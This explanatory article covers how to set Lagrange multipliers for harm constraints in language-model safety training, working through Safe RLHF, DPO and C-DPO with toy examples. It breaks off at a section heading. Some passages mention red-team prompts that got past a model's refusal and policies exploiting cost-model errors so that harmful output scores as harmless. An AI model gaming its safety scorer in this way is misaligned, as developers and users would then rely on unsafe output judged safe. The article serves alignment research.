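# Setting Lagrange multipliers for safety constraints in language-model alignment without online rollouts

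## What does the multiplier do, and why is its right value hard to know in advance?

In the safety training of language models, a Lagrange multiplier is a non-negative number, λ, that sets how much the harmfulness of a model's responses counts against their helpfulness. The term comes from constrained optimisation, which maximises one quantity while keeping another within a limit. Here the goal is to maximise average helpfulness while keeping average harmfulness under a limit the developer chooses.

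Helpfulness and safety conflict often enough to matter. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer is more helpful, but a refusal that mentions the legal risks is safer. The developer chooses the limit on harm, but the right λ for that limit depends on how the model will behave after training with that same λ. The usual solution is to sample responses from the model during training, measure how harmful they are, and adjust λ accordingly. These samples are called online rollouts. They take a lot of computation for a large model, which is why there is interest in setting λ from data that already exist before training starts.

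### Preference training with a limit on harm

Preference training begins with a reference model that already follows instructions, usually because developers have fine-tuned it on good example answers. People compare pairs of its responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score r that predicts their choices. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Under this assumption, people prefer a response that scores one point higher than the other about 73% of the time. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores.

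Dai and colleagues added a second scorer, a cost model, which gives each response a cost c that is higher for more harmful responses. Their annotators ranked each pair of responses separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and the cost model is trained on the harmlessness rankings. The annotators also labeled each response safe or unsafe by checking it against 14 categories of harm. These labels set the zero point of the cost, so that harmful responses tend to get a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost.

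The language model is then trained to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two models multiplied by a coefficient, β, so a larger β penalizes the same divergence more. The KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for that response to the reference model's. It is zero if the two models are identical. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of responses it learned from, and a model trained without the penalty can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) lists this method as one of the two most popular alignment techniques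 with a grounding in theory.

With the safety limit added, the problem is

maximise E[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)  subject to  E[c] ≤ d

where π is the model in training (the literature calls it the policy), π_ref is the reference model, and d is the threshold, the highest expected cost allowed. The expectations run over prompts and over π's own responses.

The limit applies to the average cost of responses. Dai and colleagues first wrote down a stricter goal, in which every response to every prompt has a cost of at most zero, but gave it up because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee it. The average can meet the limit even if a few responses are very harmful, as long as enough others are mild. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, study the same mathematical problem with fixed data, though their constraint is a minimum level of welfare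 for a protected group. They state that a guarantee of this type covers the average over a given distribution of prompts, but not any single prompt or response, or a deployment where users send different prompts.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning method that comes up constantly in this literature. In each round, the current model generates a batch of responses and the reward model scores them, minus the KL penalty. The algorithm then makes several passes over the batch, raising the probability of what scored better than expected and lowering the rest. PPO needs rollouts because each new round uses fresh responses from the updated model. To keep any one round from changing the model too much, PPO clips the update. Once the probability of a choice has moved outside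 a narrow band around its old value, say 0.8 to 1.2 times, moving it further in the favoured direction no longer improves the training objective.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does away with the loop. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the KL-penalised problem with a single reward has a known ideal solution, and turned the formula around, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the model: r = β·log(π/π_ref), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so when this expression goes into the Bradley–Terry formula the awkward term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute on stored pairs of a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻:

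−log σ( β·log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β·log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] )

Minimising the DPO loss makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the strongest effect on pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the model during training.

### Turning the limit into a price

Both algorithms maximise a single score, and neither has a slot for a limit. The Lagrangian supplies one by moving the limit into the objective:

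L(π, λ) = E[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ·(E[c] − d)

Once λ is fixed, λd is a constant, so maximising L over models is ordinary preference training with the combined score r − λc. The multiplier sets how many points of reward one point of cost is worth.

Weak duality is the easier half of the argument that some exchange rate λ reproduces the answer to the original problem. If a model respects the limit, E[c] − d is zero or negative, so for any λ ≥ 0 the last term of L adds zero or a positive amount. The maximum of L over all models, called the dual function of λ, is therefore at least as large as the best value that the constrained problem allows. Every λ ≥ 0 thus gives an upper bound on that value, and the most useful λ is the one that makes the bound as small as possible.

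The other half is that the smallest bound is exact (strong duality). The best achievable value of the objective, plotted against the threshold d, is a curve that never falls as d grows, because loosening the limit never hurts. The curve is also concave (it bends downward), because blending two models by mixing their response probabilities averages their costs and rewards, and the blend's KL penalty is no more than the average of theirs. At every interior point, a concave curve has a straight line that touches it there and never goes below it. The slope of that line at d is the optimal λ. Because β is positive, the objective is strictly concave and the constrained problem has a single best policy, as Latham and Moharrami note. Maximising L at the optimal λ therefore returns exactly that policy.

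The argument can fail at the left end of the curve, where d equals the lowest expected cost that any model can reach. The curve may be vertical there, in which case no finite slope works. Slater's condition rules this out by requiring at least one model whose expected cost is strictly below d. *Convex Optimization* (Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel) presents the general result that strict feasibility of a convex problem guarantees both that the bound is exact and that an optimal multiplier exists. The condition is easy to meet for language models. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) gives the example of a model that refuses harmful questions, which is less helpful but safe.

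Reading λ as a slope explains two of its properties. If a model trained for reward alone already meets the limit, relaxing the limit gains nothing, so the curve is flat at d and λ is zero. A positive λ would then sacrifice helpfulness for safety that the developer never asked for. If λ is positive at the optimum, the expected cost equals d exactly. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, call such a λ a "shadow price" for harmfulness. Because the correct λ leaves no slack, a slight underestimate puts the model over the limit.

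For each fixed λ, the model that maximises L also has an explicit formula, the tilted policy:

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( (r(x,y) − λc(x,y)) / β ) / Z_λ(x)

The probability π_λ gives each response y to the prompt x is the reference model's probability, scaled up if the combined score is high and down if it is low, then divided by Z_λ(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, derive π_λ by rearranging L into a part that does not depend on π and a part equal to −β times the KL divergence between π and π_λ. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so π_λ maximises L.

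### One prompt, two responses

In a toy case, there is one prompt and β = 1. Response A is helpful but harmful (r = 1, c = 1), and response B is useless but harmless (r = 0, c = −1). The reference model gives each with probability 50%.

The combined score r − λc is 1 − λ for A and λ for B, so the tilted policy picks A over B with odds of exp(1 − 2λ). The expected cost is P(A) − P(B), which equals 2P(A) − 1.

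| λ | P(A) | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | −0.46 |
| 1.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.60 |

With the threshold at d = 0, the model must give the two responses equally often, which happens when 1 − 2λ = 0, so λ = 0.5. The ideal policy is then the reference model, since the reward for A and the penalty for its harm cancel. A stricter threshold of d = −0.6 requires P(A) = 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, which gives λ = (1 + ln 4)/2 ≈ 1.19. With a lax threshold of d = 0.5, the limit does not bind, because reward-only training ends at 0.46, so λ is zero. At d = −1, Slater's condition fails. The only model that meets the limit never gives A, and no finite λ reduces the probability of A to zero.

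Even with r and c fixed, the right λ depends on the reference model and the KL coefficient β as well as the threshold. If the reference model gives A 90% of the time instead of 50%, d = 0 needs λ ≈ 1.6 rather than 0.5, because the penalty has to offset the model's initial tendency to give A as well as the reward. If the reference model stays at 50% but β drops from 1 to 0.1, d = −0.6 needs λ ≈ 0.57 rather than 1.19, and keeping λ at 1.19 would almost eliminate A. A lower β also makes the expected cost more sensitive to errors in λ. If the right λ is 0.5 and the developer uses 0.4, the expected cost is 0.10 with β = 1 and 0.76 with β = 0.1. A value of λ that worked in one training run is therefore a poor guide to the next if the reference model or β has changed.

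### The basic update

In the toy case one can solve for λ with a pencil. With a real model, the basic method is to start somewhere and correct:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(E[c] − d))

Here η is a step size. The penalty on harm, λ, rises when the model's expected cost exceeds the threshold and falls when the expected cost is below it. In the example with d = 0, η = 0.5 and a start at λ = 0, the tilted policy has an expected cost of 0.46, so λ moves to 0.23. Retraining with that λ lowers the expected cost to 0.26, and the next update raises λ to 0.36. The two updates after that give λ = 0.43 and 0.47, approaching 0.5.

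Some papers call this step dual ascent and others dual descent, but in all of them λ rises when the model is too harmful and falls when it is safer than it needs to be. The names differ because the papers use different sign conventions. Dai and colleagues write the problem as a loss to be minimised over the language model and maximised over λ, so λ is updated by ascent. Liu and colleagues maximise over the model, which makes the dual function an upper bound to be minimised over λ, and they call the update dual gradient descent. The slope of their dual function is d − E[c], so a descent step adds a multiple of E[c] − d to λ. Du and colleagues use the term "projected subgradient descent". *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) treats safety as a quantity to keep above a bound, which also flips the sign of the constraint.

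The max(0, ·) in the update, which the word "projected" refers to, keeps λ from going negative. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that the update in Liu and colleagues' method omits it and so may not solve the original problem. The toy case with d = 0.6 shows the problem. The limit does not bind there, so λ should stop at zero, but without the floor it falls to about −0.19. Training then rewards harm, and the expected cost rises from 0.46 to the limit of 0.6.

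### Thresholds and margins

Some methods state the limit as a margin instead of a threshold. A margin b requires the trained model's expected cost to be at least b lower than the reference model's:

E_ref[c] − E[c] ≥ b,  with b = E_ref[c] − d

In the toy case the reference model's expected cost is 0, so a threshold of −0.6 is a margin of 0.6. For a given reference model and cost model, the threshold and margin forms give the same policies and the same λ, and anyone who knows E_ref[c] can convert between them.

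A fixed threshold and a margin require different things of the cost model. Preferences reveal only cost differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding five points to the cost of every response to one prompt changes no predicted preference. It also leaves the tilted policy unchanged, because the shift cancels in Z_λ(x). But it raises the expected cost, so the same fixed threshold imposes a different constraint. A margin is unaffected because the shift appears on both sides, which is one of Huang and colleagues' reasons for preferring margins. Latham and Moharrami note that an absolute threshold needs scores with a specified zero. Dai and colleagues try to provide that zero by marking responses as safe or unsafe.

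The margin measures only how much the expected cost falls, so a trained model can satisfy it and still finish on the harmful side of zero. For example, the reference model that gives A 90% of the time has an expected cost of 0.8, and a margin of 0.6 lets the trained model finish at 0.2.

### Whose expected cost?

λ is hard to set in advance because its update depends on E[c], the expected cost of the model being trained, and that model does not yet exist when the developer collects the data. At that point the developer has only the reference model and perhaps a stored set of its responses with their scores.

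Using the stored average in place of E[c] gives the wrong λ. In the toy case with d = 0, the reference model's expected cost is exactly 0, so the update registers no violation and λ stays at zero. Training then maximises reward alone and produces a model with an expected cost of 0.46. With d = −0.6, the stored average exceeds the threshold by 0.6 at every step, regardless of λ, so λ grows without bound.

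The tilted policy partly solves this problem. Because it is a reweighting of the reference model, its expected cost for any λ can be predicted by reweighting scored reference responses, and the methods that compute λ once before training build on this. But training only approximates the tilted policy. In the strong duality argument, π could be any set of response probabilities, and a neural network cannot represent all of them. Du and colleagues note that the constrained problem can stop being convex once the network's weights are the variables. Training on finite data adds further errors. If the trained network differs from π_λ, the λ that was right for π_λ may be wrong for the network.

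How much a developer can avoid sampling from the trained model depends on what the samples are for, and the phrase "without rollouts" often doesn't distinguish between three purposes. The first is to train the policy, which PPO does with new samples in every round and DPO does without them. The second is to update λ, using responses from the current model to estimate E[c] for the next step. A method can drop the sampling for training and keep the sampling for λ. Du and colleagues' algorithm, for instance, trains on stored pairs but, as they specify it, draws new responses from the current model after each round and relies on people to judge whether they are safe. The third purpose is to check the result after training, when the weights and λ no longer change. Liu and colleagues did this with 2,000 test prompts and five responses to each. Responses drawn from the reference model before training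 serve none of these purposes and belong to the fixed data.

A method that sets λ entirely from fixed data does not sample responses to adjust λ, so it loses the feedback that corrects a bad guess in the basic update. It can still use the final check, which requires far fewer responses than a training run. The check measures the expected cost of the network itself, whereas the fixed data could only predict the cost of the tilted policy.

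## How does Safe RLHF adjust the multiplier during reinforcement learning?

Safe RLHF updates λ during training by scoring the responses the model generates. PPO already needs fresh responses in every round, so the main extra work is running the cost model on them to get the expected cost for the basic update. Most later methods try to get the same result with less computation.

### From separate labels to a single loss

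Safe RLHF starts from separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness, which annotators give more consistently than a single overall preference. On responses from the first round, Dai and colleagues found that annotators agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but 61.65% on overall preference. PPO on the overall preference made the model more helpful but improved its harmlessness far less than Safe RLHF did. A single label also provides no separate helpfulness and safety scores for λ to weight, because each annotator has already traded one against the other.

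For a pair with a more harmful response y₁ and a less harmful one y₂, the cost model's loss is

−log σ(c₁ − c₂) − log σ(s₁c₁) − log σ(s₂c₂)

where s is +1 if annotators labeled the response harmful and −1 if they labeled it safe. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry comparison. The other two set the zero point by penalising a cost with the wrong sign. In effect they compare each response with an imaginary one that sits exactly on the border of harm and has a cost of zero. The comparisons between real responses matter as well: when Dai and colleagues used the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less.

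During PPO, the reward and cost models each score a finished response, while the KL penalty applies token by token (a token is a word or part of one). Safe RLHF puts half of the KL penalty into the reward and half into the cost, so straying from the reference model lowers the one and raises the other. PPO then works out how each choice compared with expectations on both signals, subtracts λ times the cost part from the reward part, and divides by 1 + λ. Leaving aside PPO's clipping, training maximises the average of

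(r − λc)/(1 + λ) − (β/2)·log(π/π_ref)

Dividing by 1 + λ stops a large λ from inflating the updates, but it also changes the effect of a given λ. Multiplying the objective through by 1 + λ gives back the score r − λc, but with a KL coefficient of β(1 + λ)/2 instead of β. The two coefficients are equal only at λ = 1. In the toy case with β = 1, a threshold of −0.6 needs λ ≈ 1.30 under Safe RLHF, compared with 1.19 under a fixed KL coefficient. The cost also has a floor because the KL penalty grows with λ. However large λ gets, the ideal policy gives response A at least 1.8% of the time. A λ from a Safe RLHF run therefore needs converting before use in a method with a fixed KL coefficient.

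### How fast λ moves

In the notation used here, the update rule in the appendix of Dai and colleagues' paper is

ln λ ← ln λ + α·λ·(E[c] − d)

where α is the step size. One batch of responses gives a noisy estimate of E[c], so the algorithm uses a moving average of recent cost-model scores. The extra λ on the right comes from the chain rule, because the slope of λ(E[c] − d) with respect to ln λ is λ(E[c] − d). Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive without the max(0, ·) of the basic update. It also means that λ can approach zero but never reach it, and that a run cannot start there.

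For a given violation, the basic update changes λ by the same amount whatever its current value, while the logarithmic update changes it more when λ is larger. With α = 0.01 and a steady violation of 1, the logarithmic update takes about 500 steps to raise λ from 0.1 to 0.2, but only 11 to raise it from 5 to 10. If λ has shrunk because the model has been safe for a while, a new drift towards harm is penalised only weakly at first. If λ is already high and the violation persists, λ can grow out of control. The starting value and step size therefore matter more than is obvious from the formula. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of an open-source library for safe reinforcement learning, notes that users often have to set the starting value by hand even with the basic update.

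### Three rounds with fresh attacks

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples. It suited the experiment because its responses to the evaluation prompts split almost evenly between harmful and harmless. They ran the whole procedure three times and called the resulting models Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round, the latest model answered a new mix of prompts, annotators labeled the answers, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models before running PPO. The model from one round became the reference model for the next.

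Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model by hand (red-teaming) and added the successful prompts to the prompt set. Beaver-v1, for example, would not judge officials by race when asked directly but would write a Python program that did. The table lists the settings for λ alongside the prompt and label counts that Dai and colleagues give.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
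|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 5,318 | 4,893 | 5,550 |
| Red-team prompts among them | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Response pairs with both responses unsafe | 44% | 21% | 6% |
| Threshold d | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step size α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The KL coefficient β was 0.1 throughout. The threshold dropped from 0 to −3 after the first round, but each round had its own cost model, so the two thresholds are not on quite the same scale. With an adaptive λ, the developer doesn't have to choose a weight but still has to choose a threshold, a starting value and a step size. Dai and colleagues changed all three between rounds.

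Human annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses on the evaluation set harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Human judges also rated Beaver-v3 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, which on the usual Elo scale correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. GPT-4 rated it 245 points higher for helpfulness and 268 points higher for harmlessness. The evaluation set included a held-out tenth of the red-team prompts from each phase, so it tested the model on attacks as well as ordinary harmful questions.

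These improvements are large, but each round introduced new prompts, labels and scorers as well as a changing λ, so the before-and-after figures cannot show how much each contributed.

### Did the moving λ help?

In a more direct test, Dai and colleagues replaced λ with a fixed weight ν, so that PPO maximised r − νc throughout. They tried seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100 and used GPT-4 to compare each resulting model with Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 and below favoured helpfulness at the expense of safety, and weights of 5 and above did the reverse. The moderate weights, 1 and 2, improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did.

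This result is hard to reconcile with the theory, which implies that training from scratch with λ fixed at its optimal value should do just as well. One possible explanation is that the grid was too coarse. It has no values between 0.5 and 1 or between 2 and 5, and with a KL coefficient as low as 0.1, the expected cost can change a lot over such gaps. Another is that the fixed-weight score, as Dai and colleagues write it, is not divided by 1 + ν, so a large ν also makes the KL penalty small relative to the score. A third is that a network trained under a high λ and then a low one may reach a policy that no constant λ would produce.

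If the third explanation is correct, no fixed λ could reproduce the result, which would be a problem for anyone who hopes to compute λ once. The experiment does not settle which explanation is right, but it does show that a λ guessed from a short list of round numbers can easily be worse than one that is adjusted during training.

### What the rollouts buy

Safe RLHF updates λ using the scores of responses sampled from the current network, so it does not need the network to match the tilted policy or a stored dataset to resemble the network's responses. If PPO gets stuck or drifts, the scores reflect this and λ changes accordingly.

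Those scores still come from a learned cost model. On test pairs, the three cost models picked the more harmful response 74% to 76% of the time. They classified single responses as safe or harmful with 96% accuracy in the first round and about 85% in the next two. PPO searches for responses that score well, so it can find responses that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless. The average cost then falls, λ falls with it, and the pressure towards safety eases even though the responses are no safer. More rollouts do not help, because the same cost model scores all of them. Going back to the annotators between rounds did help Dai and colleagues.

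The update also doesn't reflect how the model responds to prompts that are missing from the training mix. Beaver-v1 would write the racist program, but this could not raise λ in the first round because that round had no red-team prompts.

### Lag and oscillation

A moving average smooths out noise by including scores from earlier versions of the model, but this delays λ's response. In the toy case with d = 0 and β = 1, if the policy retrains fully after every change in λ and the basic update uses the policy's current cost, λ settles at 0.5 for any step size below 2, provided it starts nearby. If the update instead uses the cost from one step earlier, the limit falls to 1, and with larger steps λ overshoots by more each time. With β = 0.1, both limits are ten times smaller because the cost reacts more sharply to λ.

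In PPO the policy also lags, because each round changes it only slightly. If the model is too harmful, λ rises and the model gradually becomes safer, but by the time its cost falls to the threshold, λ is already too high. The model keeps getting more cautious as λ starts to fall, and the same overshoot then happens in the other direction.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows this behaviour in a simple game. One player picks x to maximise the product xy, and the other picks y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both take gradient steps of size a at the same time, the updates are x ← x + ay and y ← y − ax. Each step rotates the point (x, y) around the solution and multiplies its distance from the solution by √(1 + a²), so the point spirals outward however small a is. Starting at (1, 0)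 with a = 0.1, the point is 1.64 away from the solution after 100 steps, although the average of all the points visited is only 0.26 away.

Many guarantees for this kind of training concern that average. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, summarise the guarantees for primal-dual methods, which alternate between updating the policy and its multipliers. In the idealised problem, the averaged policy and averaged multipliers converge to the solution. For general smooth policies, earlier work bounds the averaged error after K steps at a rate of 1/√K for the objective and a slower 1/K^(1/4) for the constraint violation. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that Safe RLHF was introduced without a guaranteed convergence rate, and they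 propose algorithms that have one.

An average is of little use to a developer who releases the last model. Suppose training in the toy case swings between a model that gives A 73% of the time and one that gives it 27% of the time. Their average meets a threshold of zero exactly, but the last model has an expected cost of either 0.46 or −0.46, depending on when training stops. To deploy the average, the developer would have to keep many checkpoints and choose one at random for each response. The theorems do not cover averaging the networks' weights instead.

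Unlike the game above, preference training for language models has a KL penalty, which damps the rotation. Li and colleagues still show standard updates failing on a two-response problem with this penalty, but they use β = 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6 for both the policy and λ. A linear approximation around the solution indicates that simultaneous updates would converge to it if the step for λ were below about 0.24. Standard updates still lack a convergence guarantee, but a smaller step may often be enough.

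### A limit on the score and a look ahead

Moskovitz and colleagues address the problem with learned scorers. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations, using two automatic scores as rewards: how much the wording overlapped with a reference reply, and how well the intent matched. As either score rose during training, a separate measure of quality rose and then fell. They call the turning point a proxy point because beyond it the score is no longer a good proxy for quality.

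Moskovitz and colleagues use the proxy points as thresholds and set each reward's weight during training with Lagrange multipliers. In one version, the main objective is to stay close to the original model, and each reward must reach its proxy point. With an inequality constraint, the multiplier drops to zero once the reward is high enough, but the reward may keep climbing as a side effect of other training. An equality constraint holds the reward at the proxy point, using a multiplier that can turn negative. They report better evaluation scores than with fixed weights, though they evaluated with an average of other automatic measures and no human judges.

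The idea carries over to the helpfulness reward more easily than to the safety cost. An equality constraint on cost would reward harm whenever the model became safer than the threshold, the same fault that appears when an update lets λ go negative. The method also requires finding proxy points, which *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization* does either through several training runs or by querying the quality measure repeatedly during one run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the approach with a learned reward model but still needed a more trusted "gold" model to locate the turning point.

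Li and colleagues instead change how λ is updated. Their optimistic method predicts where the policy and λ are heading and corrects the current step accordingly. In the language-model experiment, this amounts to replacing the latest violation g_t in the update with 2g_t − g_{t−1}. If the violation falls from 0.4 to 0.3, λ rises as though the violation were 0.2. If it falls from 0.4 to 0.1, λ starts to decrease while the model is still over the limit, because the violation is falling fast enough to overshoot the limit. OmniSafe offers a related update from control engineering, in which λ responds to the violation's size, accumulated total and rate of change.

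In the ideal case, where the policy can assign any probabilities to responses, Li and colleagues prove that the last policy and the last λ converge, with an error that shrinks by a constant factor per step. The proof needs Slater's condition, bounded scores, and a reference model that gives every response at least some minimum probability. For neural networks, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the best policy that the network can represent. Its size depends on the errors in each training step and on that minimum probability. The minimum is tiny for language models, because any particular response of several hundred tokens is extremely unlikely, so the theorem gives little assurance that the neighbourhood is small.

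The experiment used Alpaca-7B and the public reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The optimistic version ended within the safety limit with competitive reward, while standard updates ended less safe. But Li and colleagues deliberately chose large steps to make the standard method unstable. Their step size for λ was 0.5, at least 12 times what Dai and colleagues used, and their learning rate for the language model was about five times higher. They also used the same reward and cost models for training and evaluation. The result supports the optimistic update as protection against badly chosen step sizes, which is useful when each run is expensive. It doesn't show that the original Beaver runs oscillated.

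### Capping λ

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, extended the method to models that take images as well as text, and found training much less stable. Simple updates of λ could make the model collapse. They went back to an additive update and kept λ between zero and a maximum, ν_max:

λ ← the nearest point in [0, ν_max] to λ + α·(E[c] − d)

In the training run that Safe RLHF describes, the initial model's cost was above the threshold and λ rose quickly to its cap. λ stayed there while the model became safer, then oscillated as the cost hovered around the threshold, and finally declined to zero.

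A cap prevents the runaway growth that the logarithmic update allows, but it can also make the cost limit impossible to meet. In the toy case with β = 1 and d = −0.6, the basic problem needs λ = 1.19. With a cap of 1, the expected cost never falls below −0.46, which is above the threshold, however long training lasts. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states that restricting the multiplier to a bounded set leaves the constrained problem unchanged if the set contains an optimal multiplier. A developer does not know the optimal multiplier in advance, but a λ that stays at its cap until the end of training is a clear warning that the cap may be too low.

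Slater's condition also gives a way to choose a cap on λ that is guaranteed to be high enough. If a model meets the limit with some margin, the optimal λ cannot exceed the gap between the best achievable objective and that model's objective, divided by the margin. In the toy case, a model that always gives B has a margin of 0.4. Using the reward-only optimum as an upper estimate of the best objective gives a cap of about 3.3, well above the 1.19 needed.

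Ji and colleagues also compared fixed and moving multipliers on Qwen2-VL-7B, Alibaba's open model. With a fixed λ, results depended heavily on the value chosen, and extreme values produced gibberish. With a moving λ, helpfulness and safety both reached win rates of around 70% against the original model, as judged by GPT-4o, regardless of λ's starting value. This agrees with Dai and colleagues' finding and adds evidence on sensitivity to the starting value, though a win rate does not measure whether the expected cost was below the threshold.

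Because λ declines to zero, copying its final value into a fixed-weight method would remove the safety penalty altogether. At an exact optimum, λ = 0 means that reward-only training would have met the limit without a penalty. But for another of their models, LLaVA-1.6-7B, PPO on helpfulness alone produced responses that GPT-4o judged slightly less safe than the original model's. It is more likely that the earlier, high values of λ made the model safe and that training stopped before it became less safe again.

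*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps Safe RLHF's PPO machinery but replaces the moving λ with a fixed penalty, while Du and colleagues drop PPO and keep a moving λ. In one variant, they started with a model already trained at λ = 2 and ran 20 more steps of preference training, which took less than an hour. λ rose while the model's cost was above the threshold and fell once it was below. They had compared several thresholds and chosen 1.495, which counts as harmful under the Beaver cost model that scored the results.

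## Do constrained versions of DPO really avoid sampling from the model?

DPO itself needs no rollouts, but versions with a safety limit usually sample from the model to set λ. In Liu and colleagues' constrained DPO (C-DPO), the model trains only on stored pairs, but each update of λ needs several thousand responses from the newly trained model.

### The C-DPO loop

For a given λ, DPO needs pairs in which the preferred response is the one with the higher combined score, r − λc. The stored data have one set of labels for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and neither will do. C-DPO fills the gap with a reward model and a cost model, which score every stored response once before training begins. Each round then has four steps:

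1. In every stored pair, make the response with the higher r − λc the preferred one.
2. Train a model on these pairs with DPO.
3. Sample responses from that model, score them, and average the rewards and the costs.
4. Apply the basic update to λ, but without the floor at zero.

After the last round, the method outputs the model with the highest average reward among those whose average cost was below the threshold. It therefore uses the sampled responses to choose the final model as well as to update λ.

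Relabelling the pairs for a new λ takes only arithmetic, because the reward and cost scores stay the same. Suppose response 1 has 2 points more reward than response 2 and 4 points more cost. Response 1 is then preferred only if λ is below 0.5. A response that is both more helpful and less harmful is preferred at every λ ≥ 0. The label can therefore change only when helpfulness and safety conflict, and the λ at which it changes depends on the pair.

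Liu and colleagues started from LLaMA-2-7B fine-tuned on BeaverTails, a dataset of questions with answers that experts compared separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used 15,000 of its pairs for DPO and ran 15 rounds with a threshold of zero. Their settings allow DPO up to 3,000 steps of 16 pairs each, or about three passes over the data.

To update λ, they drew 1,000 prompts at random from the training data and sampled four responses to each, for a total of 4,000 responses per round and 60,000 over the whole run. Each response was up to 512 tokens long. They wanted to use every prompt and many more responses, but judged that this would take too much computation.

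λ started at 0.5 with a step size of 0.04 and settled near 0.4, which Liu and colleagues take to be close to the optimal value. The start was a lucky one, but a poor guess would not have cost much here. Ordinary DPO gave an average cost of about 12 on their test prompts, so a run that began at λ = 0 would have jumped to about 0.5 after a single round.

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* objects that this kind of loop takes a long time, because it trains a new model for every λ, and that noisy estimates of each model's cost can make learning unstable. The first objection looks stronger. If every round uses its full allowance, C-DPO needs 45,000 DPO steps to produce one model. The noise is modest. Individual costs near the solution have a standard deviation of about 17, so the average of 4,000 responses has a standard error of 0.26 if all are independent,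 and at most twice that if responses to the same prompt tend to have similar costs. With a step size of 0.04, this error moves λ by 0.01 or 0.02 per round.

The noise matters more when choosing the final model. A model whose true average cost is slightly above zero can easily have a measured average slightly below it, and the selection rule favours models close to the limit because they tend to have the highest reward.

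### What C-DPO achieved

The table gives the average scores that Liu and colleagues report on their test prompts, with the standard deviation of the cost across responses.

| Model | Reward | Cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.78 | 10.63 | 19.72 |
| DPO for helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 |
| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF) | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 |
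| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 |

The DPO model was trained on pairs that the reward model had relabelled, so it is what C-DPO would produce at λ = 0. Three of the rows therefore show the effect of λ alone. Raising it from 0 to 0.4 lowered the average cost by 13 points and the average reward by 1.9. Most of the excess cost came from the reference model, which was already far over the limit, and training for helpfulness added less than 2 points.

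The comparison with Beaver-v1 is less informative about the two methods, because Beaver-v1 started from a different model, Alpaca-7B, and ended far below the threshold, where some loss of reward is expected. C-DPO at λ = 1 is the fairer match, with 2.5 points more reward and 2.2 points more cost. The reward and cost models that scored the test responses also labelled the C-DPO training pairs, so any mistakes they make favour C-DPO.

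At λ = 0.4, the average cost is just under the limit, but the costs of individual responses spread very widely around it. Both this model and the λ = 1 model satisfy the constraint as written, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the λ = 0.4 model gives more harmful responses. On a question about smuggling goods across a border, the λ = 1 model turned to licences and customs declarations, while the λ = 0.4 model described how to smuggle.

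### Labels without probabilities

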